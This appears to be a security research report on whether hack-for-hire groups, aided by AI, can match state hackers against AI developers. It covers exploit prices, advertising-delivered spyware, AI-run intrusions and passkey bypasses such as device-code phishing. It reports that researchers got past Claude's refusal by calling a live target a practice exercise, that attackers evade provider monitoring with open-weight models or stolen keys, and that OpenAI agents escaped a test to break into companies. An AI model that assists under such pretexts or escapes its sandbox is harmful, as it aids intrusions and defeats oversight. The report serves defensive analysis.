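A state team's first steps can look just like a hired hacker's. *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026) reports that a China-aligned group targeted the logins of AI policy experts by posing as a former White House official and an Anthropic employee. Hired hackers used essentially the same trick when they approached an Egyptian journalist with a job offer on LinkedIn.

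Star Blizzard, a group linked to Russia, stole data and identities from an American organisation in late 2025 and used them to deceive and break into another (Arghire, 2026, *Russian APT Poses as Employee of Hacked Firm to Breach Another US Organisation*). A message that seems to come from a real colleague at a partner firm, and mentions real business, is much harder to spot than a fake warning from Apple. Any hired firm with access to one mailbox could try this, since it needs no exploit. But a hired firm usually hands the mailbox to its client and goes on to the next job, while a state team can use each victim to prepare an attack on another.

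North Korea offers the clearest evidence that a state can operate without zero-days. Charrier and colleagues attributed five zero-days to its hackers in 2024 and none in 2025. Also in 2025, North Korean workers inside foreign companies went unnoticed for as long as other countries' spies did. In 2026, the North Korean group Jade Sleet entered the Indian provider through one engineer's laptop.

A hired group's reliance on phishing is weak evidence of whether it could get into a company. But phishing by email, the method hired hackers use most, is no longer a common way in. It began 6 per cent of the intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025, and Kutscher thinks better automatic filters are the reason. Exploits of software flaws began 32 per cent, and phishing by telephone, in which the caller might pretend to be a locked-out employee, began 11 per cent. These figures cover only intrusions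 at organisations that Mandiant helped, so they would not include a hired hacker's theft of email from a researcher's private account. Hired hackers could also start phishing by telephone, which takes patience and a plausible story but no rare technical skill.

An AI developer can't reliably tell from the first phishing message whether hired hackers or a state team sent it. The two differ mostly in what they do after they get in and how long they can keep doing it.

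### Buying the missing exploits

Hired hackers who can't find new software flaws might buy them. Malwarebytes' *Leaks show Intellexa burning zero-days to keep Predator spyware running* puts the price of a reliable exploit for Google's Chrome browser at $100,000 to $300,000. In 2019 the broker Zerodium offered millions of dollars for exploits that would take over a phone without the user clicking anything and keep control of it. Some of the phone attacks discovered in 2025 combined three or more flaws, which helps explain such prices.

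One Chrome exploit would have cost Appin between a tenth and a third of its estimated revenue in its 2009 financial year. The purchase would also have been risky, because an exploit loses most of its value once somebody discovers and patches the flaw. Suppose a firm pays $200,000 for an exploit, and each use carries a 5 per cent chance of exposing it. The exploit would then last 20 uses on average, at $10,000 each. That is far too much for a job that pays a few hundred dollars. The expense could make sense at the prices Chinese agencies paid i-Soon, which started at about $10,000 a mailbox, or for a rich company that badly wanted a rival's secrets.

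Exploits also get cheaper as they spread. Adex, an advertising security business, retells Google's account of Coruna, a kit for breaking into iPhones. Google first captured part of it in February 2025, when somebody was using it against a handful of devices. By December a financially motivated group was using it against any iPhone user who visited its fake cryptocurrency exchanges. According to Google's *The Proliferation of DarkSword*, multiple spyware vendors and suspected state groups have used another iPhone kit, DarkSword, since at least November 2025, against targets in Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Malaysia and Ukraine. A hired group could plausibly obtain such a kit second-hand, but by then Apple would have had more time to find and fix the flaws, and an AI developer can require its staff to keep their phones up to date.

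#### Spyware that arrives with an advertisement

A service from Discover-Tech, an Israeli company that presented itself as an ordinary advertising business, is a striking recent example of what attackers can buy. In October 2026, Citizen Lab published the first technical proof that attackers had used targeted advertisements to infect devices with spyware without the user clicking anything. It has high confidence that Candiru, a spyware vendor that the United States blacklisted in 2021, infected devices at the broadcaster Al Jazeera this way.

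The method relies on the split-second auctions in which advertisers bid to show an advertisement to someone opening a web page or an app. *Inside the Spyware Pipeline Hidden in Online Advertising* (Kaňuchová, 2026) explains that Discover-Tech's customers could pick out an individual by an advertising number, a cookie or an internet address. When the advertisement loaded, it contacted Discover-Tech's own server, which checked whether the viewer was a target and sent most viewers an empty reply. The companies that carried the advertisements therefore never handled the malicious code, which made the attack hard for them to detect.

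Between March and June 2026, Discover-Tech bid for about 3.77 billion advertising spaces and won roughly 442 million. Smalley's *Zero-click spyware infecting devices through online ads, researchers say* (2026) reports that its advertisements appeared on networks at the US Department of Defense and the International Atomic Energy Agency, though this does not necessarily mean that they infected any devices there. According to Reuters' *Israeli firm used online ads to run vast spy operation, researchers say* (2026), Confiant, an advertising security firm that also investigated, could tie only a tiny fraction of the advertisements to Candiru. The number of infections at Al Jazeera is also uncertain, because Kaňuchová writes that the attackers targeted at least 45 devices, while Smalley writes that they infected devices belonging to at least 45 journalists.

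An attack like this would spare hired hackers their usual difficulty of getting a careful person to click. A researcher with a hardware key and years of security training could still have a device's contents stolen after opening a news site. Blocking advertisements helps, and Charrier and colleagues recommend it along with the protection modes Apple and Google offer people at high risk.

#### Whether a private client could get it

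Smalley writes that Discover-Tech let spyware operators get round the usual barriers, including the restriction of sales to government officials. If that is right, a private client might be able to order an infection. But the claim is one sentence in a news article, with no example of a private buyer. Citizen Lab, by contrast, describes Discover-Tech as a link between online advertising and states that carry out targeted espionage. A private client with access to the advertising platform would also still need an exploit and spyware, and a vendor that supplied them to a private company would risk its government business.

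Phone tracking may be easier for a private client to buy than phone infection. Citizen Lab found that another user of Discover-Tech's software was matching phones' advertising IDs to telephone numbers. It named this user Dark Cartographer, and Smalley does not say who it was. A hired hacker who could do the same would know which phones belonged to an AI developer's staff and could then send them convincing messages.

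The advertising industry's checks were not much of an obstacle either. Google and an industry body listed Discover-Tech as certified or approved from 2020 until October 2026, and Kaňuchová reports that this vetting relies mainly on what companies say about themselves. A hired group with a respectable-looking front company might also pass it.

A client could also turn to a friendly government, which might spy on a foreign AI developer for a national company, though a state would then be doing the hacking. Or a broker might sell to someone it shouldn't, as American officials say Operation Zero did with tools stolen from an American company. So a private client could perhaps obtain advanced spyware, but there is no good evidence that one has obtained Candiru's.

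#### What an exploit does not provide

Spyware vendors mostly target phones and browsers, so the exploits they sell are poorly suited to reaching a company's servers. A hired group that bought one would still need a way to get from a researcher's phone into the company's network and then stay there.

Criminals sell access to networks, and the handover has become much faster. In 2022, a criminal who had broken into a network typically took more than eight hours to hand access to another group. By 2025 the median was 22 seconds, Kutscher reports, because the seller often installs the buyer's tools during the first break-in. But buyers mostly want to lock files and demand money quickly, so they have little use for software that hides in a router for a year. Sellers who break into whatever is easiest are also unlikely to have access to a hardened AI developer.

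A hack-for-hire group could pay someone to write that software, but it would still have to keep experienced people working on one company for months without knowing whether they would find anything the client wanted. A government can pay its team whether or not it succeeds, but few firms that are paid only for successful jobs could afford to wait 122 days. A client rich enough to pay for the time in advance could remove that obstacle, though the operation would then be much closer to a small state team than to the usual hack-for-hire service.

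## Whether AI tools are closing the gap

A hired group that can't find new software flaws itself, or afford to buy them, might now get an AI model to find them. In July 2026, three security researchers at a small firm in India used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to reach OpenAI's private code in less than 72 hours, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). The case suggests that AI can make up for a team's small size, but these researchers were already experts, and states can use the same tools.

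### The Hacktron break-in

rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob (2026), in *Hacking OpenAI*, give a dated account of the break-in. The handles belong to Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini of the security start-up Hacktron AI. They had started looking for flaws at leading AI companies a few months earlier, and they suspected that OpenAI's public help forum might offer a way into its other services, because people could log in to it with their OpenAI accounts. A company called Discourse hosted the forum and supplied its software.

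On 23 July they noticed that Discourse passed certain uploaded images to separate decoding software. They asked Claude Opus 4.8 to inspect that software, and Claude found that the installed version lacked some security fixes. One missing fix was for a fault that an attacker could exploit to run their own code on the forum's server. The software's developers had corrected the fault the year before but had not labelled the change as a security fix, so it never reached the version Discourse used.

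Turning the fault into a working attack was much harder. Trent (2026) reports in *Claude Didn’t Hack OpenAI. OpenAI’s OpSec Did* that Opus 4.8 wrote an exploit that worked only with a standard memory protection switched off, and failed over several sessions to improve on it. Anthropic released Opus 5 on the evening of 24 July. The researchers gave it the same problem, and it produced a working exploit in about three hours. They adapted the exploit to the kind of server Discourse uses, and by 06:00 UTC the next morning they controlled the forum.

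A flaw in OpenAI's login system let the researchers use login tokens from the forum to enter the same people's accounts on ChatGPT and on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Some of those people worked for OpenAI, and none of them had to click on anything. One employee had connected Codex to the company's private code, so the researchers used that account to propose a harmless change to a documentation file. They stopped at about 15:30 UTC. OpenAI confirmed that night that it had fixed the login flaw, roughly 14 hours after their first report.

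The published accounts disagree on dates. *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026) places the events in June. The researchers' timeline places them in July, as does 凤凰网's *外媒曝：黑客用Anthropic的Claude入侵了OpenAI* (2026), which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report of 17 September. Discourse published its security advisory on 28 July, so July is almost certainly right. 凤凰网 also reports that Discourse fixed the problem on 25 July, while the researchers say a fix was ready on the 27th. Discourse may have protected its own servers before preparing a fix for everyone else.

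A more important difference is permission. 凤凰网 says the researchers were taking part in OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which pays people who report flaws and shields them from legal action. But OpenAI told them that the programme explicitly excluded the forum, and that the $6,500 it paid them was only for the flaw on its own side.

The researchers say they avoided learning anything sensitive. OpenAI checked its records and found "limited" reading of private repositories' metadata and code changes. Both statements can be true, because it is hard to propose a change to a file without seeing some of the repository around it. People familiar with OpenAI's systems told the *Journal* that the repository holds the company's algorithmic secrets but probably not its model weights. The researchers chose not to look, so they couldn't confirm this.

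### What the researchers brought to the job

The work took three people three days, or nine person-days. Trent puts the cost of AI use at under $3,000 for a wider campaign, in which the researchers also tested the same image software at Slack, Meta and other companies. Both the labour and the cost are within RAND's limits for OC2, the class that fits a routine hack-for-hire job. These figures exclude the researchers' pay and the months they had already spent studying AI companies.

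They also leave out the researchers' experience. In May 2026 Hacktron AI had published a flaw in a corporate remote-access product that let an attacker log in with only a username. In the OpenAI case the researchers picked the target, worked out why the forum mattered, built a copy to test on and found the login flaw. Claude's largest contribution was the exploit. Writing exploits is the skill hired hackers most obviously lack, but a phishing firm with the same model might never have thought to examine a forum's image uploads.

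According to 凤凰网, the researchers also had a special version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic offers only to qualified security professionals. Trent adds that Claude refused to write exploits against live systems, so the researchers presented the target as a practice exercise. A criminal could tell the same lie, though a provider might notice the pattern if the account had no history of security work.

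An earlier Hacktron test gives a better idea of how much expert time such work can take. According to VPNCentral's *Researcher says Claude Opus helped build a working Chrome exploit chain*, the test took about a week, including some 20 hours of hands-on work, and $2,283 in AI fees. At an assumed rate of $200 an hour, the expert's time would add $4,000, for a total of about $6,300. A reliable Chrome exploit can cost far more, from $100,000 to $300,000, but buyers pay that for exploits that work on the current browser, while the test attacked an outdated version inside another program. Cheap exploits for old software are still useful against companies that are slow to update.

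The break-in didn't show whether OpenAI would have caught a real thief, because the researchers reported it themselves. They spent at most two hours in staff accounts and didn't try to hide, stay for weeks or remove a large amount of data. Trent writes that only Shopify noticed anything during their wider campaign, even after thousands of malformed images and repeated crashes. That suggests companies pay little attention to the servers that process images, but OpenAI may monitor its code repositories much more closely.

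The $6,500 payment was less than the roughly $10,000 that i-Soon charged Chinese agencies for its cheapest mailboxes. An equally skilled team willing to break the law could probably have sold access to OpenAI's code for far more. Exploit experts who decide to work for hire, and use AI for much of their labour, may therefore be a greater danger than phishing firms that try to learn exploit development.

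### Intrusions that AI mostly ran

Real attackers have used AI for much more than writing one exploit. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code, a version of Claude that can run programs, to attack companies and governments. The Hacker News' *CyberXero Uses Claude Code in Campaign That Stole Over 628,000 Ukrainian Records* (2026) covers a Russian-speaking criminal who breaks into systems and sells access to them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes cases involving several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands payment to keep it private.

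| Attackers | Scale | Known success | Who did the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacktron researchers, July 2026 | One AI developer | Several staff accounts and a private code repository | People chose the target and found the login flaw; Claude wrote the exploit |
| Chinese state group, September 2025 | About 30 organisations | "A handful" of intrusions | People did 10 to 20 per cent |
| CyberXero, from July 2026 | 4,708 targets scanned in one run | 429 website administration panels; data from four Ukrainian organisations | AI agents ran the global campaign; people worked by hand on selected Ukrainian targets |
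| A ShinyHunters affiliate, 2026 | More than 40 companies' cloud accounts | Over 2,100 sets of login tokens in about 34 hours | AI agents did nearly all of it |

The best evidence of AI working inside company networks comes from the Chinese state group's campaign. Once its operators approved, Claude collected passwords, tried them on other internal systems and mapped which systems they opened. At one technology company it searched databases and sorted the results by intelligence value. In Anthropic's example of finding and exploiting a flaw, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes, so the person's share was about 3 or 4 per cent of the total time. The 10 to 20 per cent in the table is higher, presumably because it includes choosing targets and setting up the system.

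Most of the group's tools were free and public, so a hired firm could copy much of the method, but it would have the same weaknesses. The group breached about one target in six, if "a handful" means five. Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery, so people had to check its results. Trying wrong passwords can also set off alarms.

Anthropic found signs that the group passed its access to other teams after the first round of spying, and that those teams continued the operations. A hack-for-hire firm may have no other team to pass its access to. AI seems to have shortened the early stages of this intrusion, while a larger organisation handled the long-term access.

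AI agents helped CyberXero attack many targets more than they helped it break into well-defended ones. Its 51 specialised agents got into about 9 per cent of the targets in the recorded run, mostly through known flaws in the website software WordPress. A hardened company would normally have fixed those flaws and would not keep its secrets on such a site. CyberXero relied on manual work for Ukrainian energy and utility companies, including a heating provider in Kharkiv. *CyberXero Used 51 AI Agents to Steal 628,000 Ukrainian Records* (Paganini, 2026) lists sensitive material from energy infrastructure among the stolen data. CyberXero did these more valuable jobs by hand, presumably because it didn't trust the agents with them.

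Other criminals have used AI to work faster. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes a group of agents working for a financially motivated attacker. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) describes criminals who approved steps proposed by AI and targeted an estimated 62 organisations, partly through flaws in equipment at the edge of the organisations' networks. Speed helps an attacker who can move on to the next victim. It is less useful when a client wants one AI developer's secrets, because there is no other victim to try and a failed attempt may put the developer on guard.

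The ShinyHunters cases are more worrying for a single company. One affiliate started with a single stolen developer token and took full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Others took more than a terabyte from a technology provider, so private criminals can remove data on the scale of model weights from at least some companies. But they planned to reveal themselves and demand a ransom, so they only had to avoid notice until they had copied the data. Anthropic doesn't describe the victim's defences.

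#### New flaws found by students

The best evidence that AI can supply exploit skills attackers lack comes from a group that included undergraduates at a Chinese university. Otto (2026), in *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, writes that the group used Claude for vulnerability research around the clock. One of its workflows examined the software inside network appliances and produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The BRICKSTORM spies hid in this kind of device. For comparison, Google attributed only 12 to 15 zero-days to state espionage groups in all of 2025.

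The number of usable flaws was probably lower, because a possible flaw may turn out to be harmless or impossible to exploit, and Claude had overstated its findings in the 2025 campaign. Even if only a quarter were usable, the group would have found about three a month, a rate of 36 a year. No publicly documented hack-for-hire firm has had a supply close to that size.

Anthropic concludes that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state operations and individuals. But it chose its most notable cases, and it sees only attackers who use Claude. The actors it lists include commercial spyware vendors but not hack-for-hire firms. Still, if students, extortionists and a lone activist can all run such campaigns, a competent hack-for-hire firm probably can too.

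To close the gap with AI tools, a hack-for-hire firm would need to be good at organising AI agents, which is a somewhat different skill from exploit development. Anthropic also studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and found that the most dangerous users now differ from the rest mainly in how well they organise AI agents, not in technical skill. Free software such as PentAGI, which CyberXero used, does part of the organising. A firm that already coordinates fake websites, phishing messages and stolen logins for dozens of clients, perhaps using AI to write the messages, may find the rest easier to learn than exploit development.

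### Models that no provider monitors

All the attackers in the table used Claude, which runs on computers that Anthropic can monitor. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the models privately. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) that these models trail the best closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity. Semafor calls them nearly as capable as the leading products and notes that an attacker can easily remove their safeguards.

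Monitoring can end an operation. In 2025 Anthropic banned the Chinese group's accounts as it found them, warned victims and contacted the authorities within about ten days of starting its investigation. A hired firm also has reason to avoid a monitored model because it sells secrecy to its clients. Its requests to Claude would leave a record of its targets on an American company's servers, where police might obtain it. Similar records exposed Appin's clients when Reuters obtained the logs of its ordering system. If a firm runs an open-weight model on its own computers, it keeps the records and can delete them.

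The firm could instead use somebody else's account. A ShinyHunters affiliate worked for about three weeks with an access key stolen from a victim's software supplier. The provider can still see the requests but will at first suspect the wrong customer. But a stolen key eventually stops working, unlike an open-weight model.

In the Hacktron case, Opus 4.8 could not write the exploit, but Opus 5 could on the night Anthropic released it, 24 July 2026. If Epoch AI's estimate that open-weight models are six to seven months behind holds for this kind of task, an open-weight model that can do the same work should appear between late January and late February 2027. The estimate is an average over many tasks, so the real date could easily be months off. A hired firm would also have to buy or rent enough chips to run the model, though that should cost much less than employing an exploit developer.

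The lag gives defenders some time to fix flaws. PYMNTS's *Faster AI Hacks Spark OpenAI-Anthropic Rift* explains that OpenAI gives its most capable security tools first to defenders whose identities it has verified, while Anthropic decided not to distribute its powerful Mythos model widely. By April 2026, OpenAI's Codex Security tool had helped fix more than 3,000 serious flaws. An attacker who gets an equally good model half a year later will find fewer flaws to exploit.

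But a fix protects only those who install it. In the Hacktron case, OpenAI's forum was still running the faulty software about a year after a fix became available. If AI helps developers publish thousands of fixes, attackers can also study those fixes for hints about where unpatched systems are weak. A six-month lead therefore helps a company that updates within days much more than one that depends on suppliers it doesn't monitor.

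### States and defenders use the same tools

AI could make hired groups far more dangerous without closing their gap with states, because state teams use it too. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking espionage operator whose activity matches that of Midnight Blizzard, the group that Google calls APT29. When a security product detected the operator's malware, AI agents rewrote it until the product no longer detected it, then prepared it for use. The operator also had a kit for breaking into iPhones and had taken over hotel Wi-Fi providers to reach particular guests. A hired firm would struggle to assemble such resources, and AI added to them.

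Otto writes that this campaign "hit" more than 20 organisations, but Anthropic counts more than 20 that the operator planned to attack, examined or attacked, so the operator may have broken into fewer. The known thefts include hundreds of gigabytes of data and a drone maker's development software, which the operator analysed over several days with AI's help. A state that stole an AI developer's code could use the same method to find the valuable parts.

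Equal help from AI need not close the gap between RAND's classes of attacker. If people do only 10 to 20 per cent of the work, as in the 2025 campaign, each accomplishes as much as five to ten people did before. An OC3 operation of 60 person-months would then be equivalent to one of 300 to 600 person-months without AI, and an OC4 operation of 1,200 to one of 6,000 to 12,000. The OC4 operation would still be 20 times as large. This calculation is generous to both because it treats AI's work as equal to a person's.

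An AI developer can face a greater threat even if the ratio between state and hired-group capacity stays the same. Suppose that breaking into its code repository takes 300 person-months of work, which a state could manage before AI but a hired group couldn't. Now that both can, the developer has many more possible attackers to worry about, including some hired by business rivals.

AI tools add labour, but they don't give hack-for-hire operators a state's legal cover or its access to telephone networks. It's harder to judge whether they close the gap in persistence, because an AI agent could wait inside a network for months at far lower cost than a human team. But the criminal campaigns described here were fast and noisy, lasting hours or days at each victim, and the operator who used AI to keep malware hidden appears to work for a state.

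AI tools also help defenders, and may do so against both kinds of attacker. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into at least five companies, Semafor reports. One victim, the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face, used a Chinese model to fight the intrusion, according to WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*. Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf said the attack had strengthened his belief in wide access to open models for defence. Open models let hired hackers avoid monitoring, but they are also useful to the hackers' victims.

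On current evidence, AI is helping small private teams do more, most clearly in finding security flaws and breaking into systems. It is much less clear that these teams are catching up with states in the later stages of an intrusion.

### A trial that could measure the gap

Researchers could settle much of this with a controlled trial. They would form some teams from people with the skills of a typical phishing firm and others from people who have worked on state intrusion teams, then give AI tools to half the teams of each kind. Every team would attack its own copy of the same hardened company, whose defenders would also have AI. Comparing the teams with and without AI would show how much the tools helped each kind.

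Anthropic judges how much AI adds to an attack by the attack's speed, scale and depth. Depth matters most against one well-defended company, so the researchers should record the furthest system each team reached, how long it went unnoticed and how much data it removed. The company would need targets of varying difficulty, from a mailbox to a code repository to a server holding dummy weights. If every team reached the mailbox and none reached the weights, the researchers would learn nothing about the gap from those two targets.

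The researchers would also have to decide in advance what counts as closing the gap. Suppose AI raised the phishing teams' success rate from 2 to 20 per cent and the former state hackers' from 50 to 70. The former state hackers would go from 25 times as likely to succeed as the phishing teams to 3.5 times as likely, but their lead would grow from 48 percentage points to 50. A developer deciding how much to spend on security should care more about the phishing teams' new 20 per cent success rate than about either comparison.

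Such a trial would be expensive. To distinguish a 10 per cent success rate from a 40 per cent one by the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 32 teams in each group, or 128 in all. They would have to repeat at least part of the trial as models improve, because Hacktron went from failure to success within hours with one new release. They should also include an open-weight model without safeguards, since a cautious hired firm would probably use one.

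AI providers could now offer evidence that is easier to gather. Anthropic could disclose how many of its 832 banned accounts belonged to suspected hack-for-hire operators, what those operators asked for and whether any of them got beyond a first login. Google could add a category for such operators to its yearly count of zero-days. If many hired groups began to appear in that count, with flaws in network equipment as well as phones, AI would be a likely reason.

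## Whether a stolen login is enough against a hardened company

Hired hackers would have little need for exploits, whether from AI or another source, if a stolen login were enough to get what their clients want. One employee's login can give access to email, shared documents and sometimes the company's code, and stealing logins is what phishing firms do best. A hardened company makes logins harder to steal and limits what each one gives access to. How well this works depends on the kind of login the company uses and how many other ways in remain.

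### Why a fake site can relay a code but not a passkey

Many companies ask staff for a password and a short-lived code sent by text message or shown in an app. These codes work well against someone who has bought a list of old passwords, but much less well against someone who is deceiving the employee at that moment. The employee types a password into a fake login page, and the attacker enters it on the genuine site. When the genuine site asks for a code, the fake page asks the employee for one too. The attacker then enters the code, and the genuine site accepts it because nothing in the code shows where the employee typed it.

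This now takes little skill, because criminals rent out kits that automate most of the steps. Microsoft (2026) describes one called Tycoon 2FA, which captured passwords and session tokens while other rented services sent the emails and hosted the pages. CyberScoop reports that the kit had an estimated 96,000 victims after 2023, and by mid-2025 accounted for about 62 per cent of the phishing attempts Microsoft blocked.

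An employee who uses a passkey or hardware key has nothing to type at login. When the employee registers one with a site, the device creates a pair of mathematically linked keys, gives the site the public one and keeps the private one. At each login, the site sends a new random number, and the device uses the private key to sign a message containing that number and the address of the site the browser is actually connected to. On a fake site, the device finds no key registered for that address. Even if an attacker obtained a signature there, the real site would reject it because the signed message would contain the fake address.

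This works even if the employee notices nothing. But it protects only the login, not the session that follows, and the company may have other ways of letting people in.

### The same attackers at Twilio and Cloudflare

In the summer of 2022, what seems to have been a single group of attackers sent text messages to staff at the American companies Twilio, which sends texts and login codes for other businesses, and Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites. The messages linked to copies of the login page that both companies used, from the login provider Okta. Employees at both companies entered their passwords, but the attackers got into only Twilio's systems, which makes the two cases a rough natural experiment.

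Twilio's *Incident Report* (2022) describes hundreds of phishing messages sent to current and former employees in mid-July. The attackers used the stolen logins to open internal administrative tools. The intrusion affected the accounts of 209 customers. The attackers also registered extra devices on the accounts of 93 people who used Authy, Twilio's app for login codes. Twilio last saw unauthorised activity on 9 August, five days after it learned of the intrusion.

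On 20 July, at least 76 Cloudflare employees received phishing messages in less than a minute, and three of them (about 4 per cent) entered their passwords on a fake login page. Cloudflare (2022) found that the page immediately sent each password to the attackers through a messaging app, then asked for a one-time code. Cloudflare's staff had no such codes because the company required a hardware key for every application. The attackers tried the correct passwords but could not log in without a key.

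Cloudflare's login records show that attackers with correct passwords could not get past the hardware key, which is direct evidence that the keys worked. Without those records, the company's quick response could explain why it lost no data and Twilio did. Cloudflare's staff began reporting the messages within about a minute, and the fake site was offline in less than 40 minutes, while Twilio faced a longer campaign. Cloudflare's account also praises some defences it sells, but it buys the keys from another company. Twilio gave keys to all its staff afterwards.

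Cloudflare's quick response would probably not have been enough without the security keys. The company reset the three stolen passwords 47 minutes after the first reports, although it was already suspending affected accounts as it found them. In a 2026 intrusion at another company, attackers were requesting access to shared documents 11 minutes after their first login attempt.

The episode is weaker evidence of what would have happened if the attackers had wanted Cloudflare in particular. They had many other targets and could move on. Okta's *Detecting Scatter Swine* describes the same group returning to an organisation with several phishing sites within hours, so they did not give up easily. Yet Cloudflare had seen no further wave by the time it published its account about three weeks later. A hired firm whose client wanted one company's secrets would have more reason to look for a way round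 the keys.

### What a passkey leaves open

An attacker who steals a session token doesn't need to log in. Malicious software on an employee's laptop can copy a token after a secure login. The Hacktron researchers entered OpenAI staff accounts with tokens from the company's help forum, without phishing anyone. A company can make stolen tokens less useful by accepting connections only from computers it manages and by making sessions expire sooner. Twilio shortened the life of some of its tokens after the 2022 attack.

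An attacker can also trick an employee into approving access on the genuine site. Okta describes how this works with a login designed for televisions and other devices on which typing a password is awkward. The television shows a short code, which its owner enters on a phone or laptop to let the television into the account. An attacker can start the same process and send the code to an employee with a plausible story. The employee enters it on the genuine site, perhaps logging in with a passkey, and unknowingly lets the attacker into the account. The passkey doesn't prevent this, because the site's address is correct.

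Malicious apps that ask for access to an account, like the one used in the attack on the Egyptian journalist Mostafa Al-A'sar, exploit the same weakness. A company can restrict such apps. It can also block device-code login except for accounts that need it, as Okta recommends for Microsoft's customers. Meeting-room equipment may need an exception, but an AI researcher's account rarely would.

Lost keys are a harder problem to solve. An employee who loses their only hardware key must be able to get back to work, so the company needs another way to identify them. An attacker can phone the help desk and claim to be that employee. If the desk resets the login after asking for a date of birth and a manager's name, the login is only as secure as those two facts are hard to find out. The company could require staff to collect a new key in person, but that would be slow and annoying for anyone working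 abroad.

Many companies also keep codes as a fallback. An account that accepts either a passkey or a text-message code is no safer from a fake site than one that accepts only the code, because the attacker can ask for the code instead. These fallbacks will probably remain common for some time. According to Pomaranski's *Can passkeys be phished?*, passkeys became the default in Microsoft's business login service on 1 September 2026. Microsoft will stop sending text and voice codes on 1 February 2027, but customers can keep using them through their own telecom provider. A company can therefore issue passkeys to everyone and still let them log in with codes.

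A company's login system doesn't protect its suppliers. Twilio delivered some of the text-message codes that Okta's customers used to log in, and it told Okta that the attackers had accessed data relevant to Okta. Okta then sent its messages mainly through another provider. A Twilio customer could have given hardware keys to all its staff and still lost whatever data Twilio held. Hardware keys do, however, remove the need for a supplier to deliver login codes.

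These routes depend on a mistake by an employee, a help-desk worker or a supplier, and only some ways of stealing tokens need a software flaw. RAND's second security level requires hardware keys or something similar for sensitive actions, which is weaker than Cloudflare's rule requiring them for every application. A company could meet the RAND requirement and still have a fallback login on its email.

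### Thefts that begin with a phone call

The best evidence that a login can be enough comes from intrusions by criminals who steal company documents and demand money to keep them private. In September, Microsoft (2026) described a series of such intrusions that began in May. An employee typically gets a call or message on a personal phone from someone claiming to be from the company's IT help desk. They say the employee's passkey or other login settings need updating at once, then send a link to a site with the company's name in its address.

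According to Microsoft, the attackers often mention passkeys only as a pretext. They use the linked site to relay the employee's password and code, or persuade the employee over the phone to approve the attackers' device on Microsoft's genuine login page. Neither method breaks passkeys, and the employee may come away thinking the account is now safer.

In one intrusion for which Microsoft published a timeline, the attackers logged in from a device that the targeted company did not manage and got past the second login step within a minute. By the fourth minute they had opened the account's security settings. From the 11th to the 50th minute they requested access to shared documents and the mailbox, and in the 14th they entered a portal for internal applications and virtual desktops. A virtual desktop is a computer inside the company that an employee operates remotely. Microsoft could not confirm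 that the attackers started one, but with it they could have had a machine on the internal network without installing anything on the employee's computer.

Across the wider campaign, attackers added their own phone number or authenticator app to victims' accounts so they could log in again later. They used automated tools to map the company's staff, permissions and files, then downloaded documents and email for hours or days. They usually took fewer than 1,000 files or emails an hour, probably to look like ordinary use. Even at 500 an hour, they could copy 12,000 in a day, possibly including many of a research group's documents.

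The attack in Microsoft's timeline shows that people with no exploits can steal a company's internal files in bulk, using the same kind of deception that hired hackers use. This weakens the view that phishing threatens only mailboxes. But the company was not hardened. It accepted a login method that attackers can relay, and it let a device it didn't manage reach internal services. Either phishing-resistant login or managed devices, the first two protections of a hardened company, should have stopped that particular sequence.

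In another case, the attackers used the passkey story and then device-code login. Microsoft says this let them bypass the second login step but doesn't say what that step was. This version is more worrying for an AI developer because it could work at a company where everyone uses a passkey. It would fail if the company had blocked device-code login, as Microsoft recommends.

#### Attackers who register their own passkey

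A related campaign may go further. *Vishing actors target Entra passkey enrollment* (Bordjiba, 2026) examines a phishing kit for Okta that criminals had used since April 2026 against companies in technology, health care, aviation and other industries. Somebody phones an employee while an operator, perhaps a second person, controls what the employee sees on the fake site. The operator can show a different page depending on whether the genuine site asks for a text code, an app code or an approval on the phone.

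The kit then leads the employee through a fake passkey registration, including a "recovery key" of random words that has no use in Microsoft's system. Bordjiba thinks the attackers probably use this time to register their own passkey on the employee's account, which would give them a phishing-resistant login to it. Microsoft sends a genuine email when someone adds a passkey, but an employee who believes they have just created one would expect that email.

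Okta had not directly observed any compromised Microsoft accounts, so this last step is an inference from the kit's design. The attackers also still need a weaker login first, because a fake site can't relay a passkey. A company can block the method by requiring an existing passkey, or a device it manages, before anyone adds a new passkey. New employees and people who have lost their passkeys don't have an existing one to use, so the company again has to rely on some other proof of identity.

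### EvilTokens and the price of these methods

Attackers can buy device-code phishing tools instead of developing their own. EvilTokens, a service launched in February 2026, sold them to other criminals along with ready-made emails, fake pages and AI tools. Microsoft linked it to more than 12,000 compromised mailboxes at over 10,000 organisations (Greig, 2026, *Two arrested in UK after Microsoft takedown of ‘Eviltokens’ AI-chatbot for cybercriminals*). In September, Microsoft announced that it had obtained court permission to take the service offline, and British police arrested two men on suspicion of related offences.

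The victims could lose control of their email without giving away a password, and changing the password did not necessarily get the attackers out. IntelFusions' *Microsoft disrupts AI phishing kit that hit 12,000 inboxes* (2026) explains that some attackers registered a new device on the account, sometimes within ten minutes, which gave them longer-lasting access. They also created mailbox rules to hide their messages. To remove the attackers, a security team has to cancel open sessions and remove unknown devices as well as reset the password.

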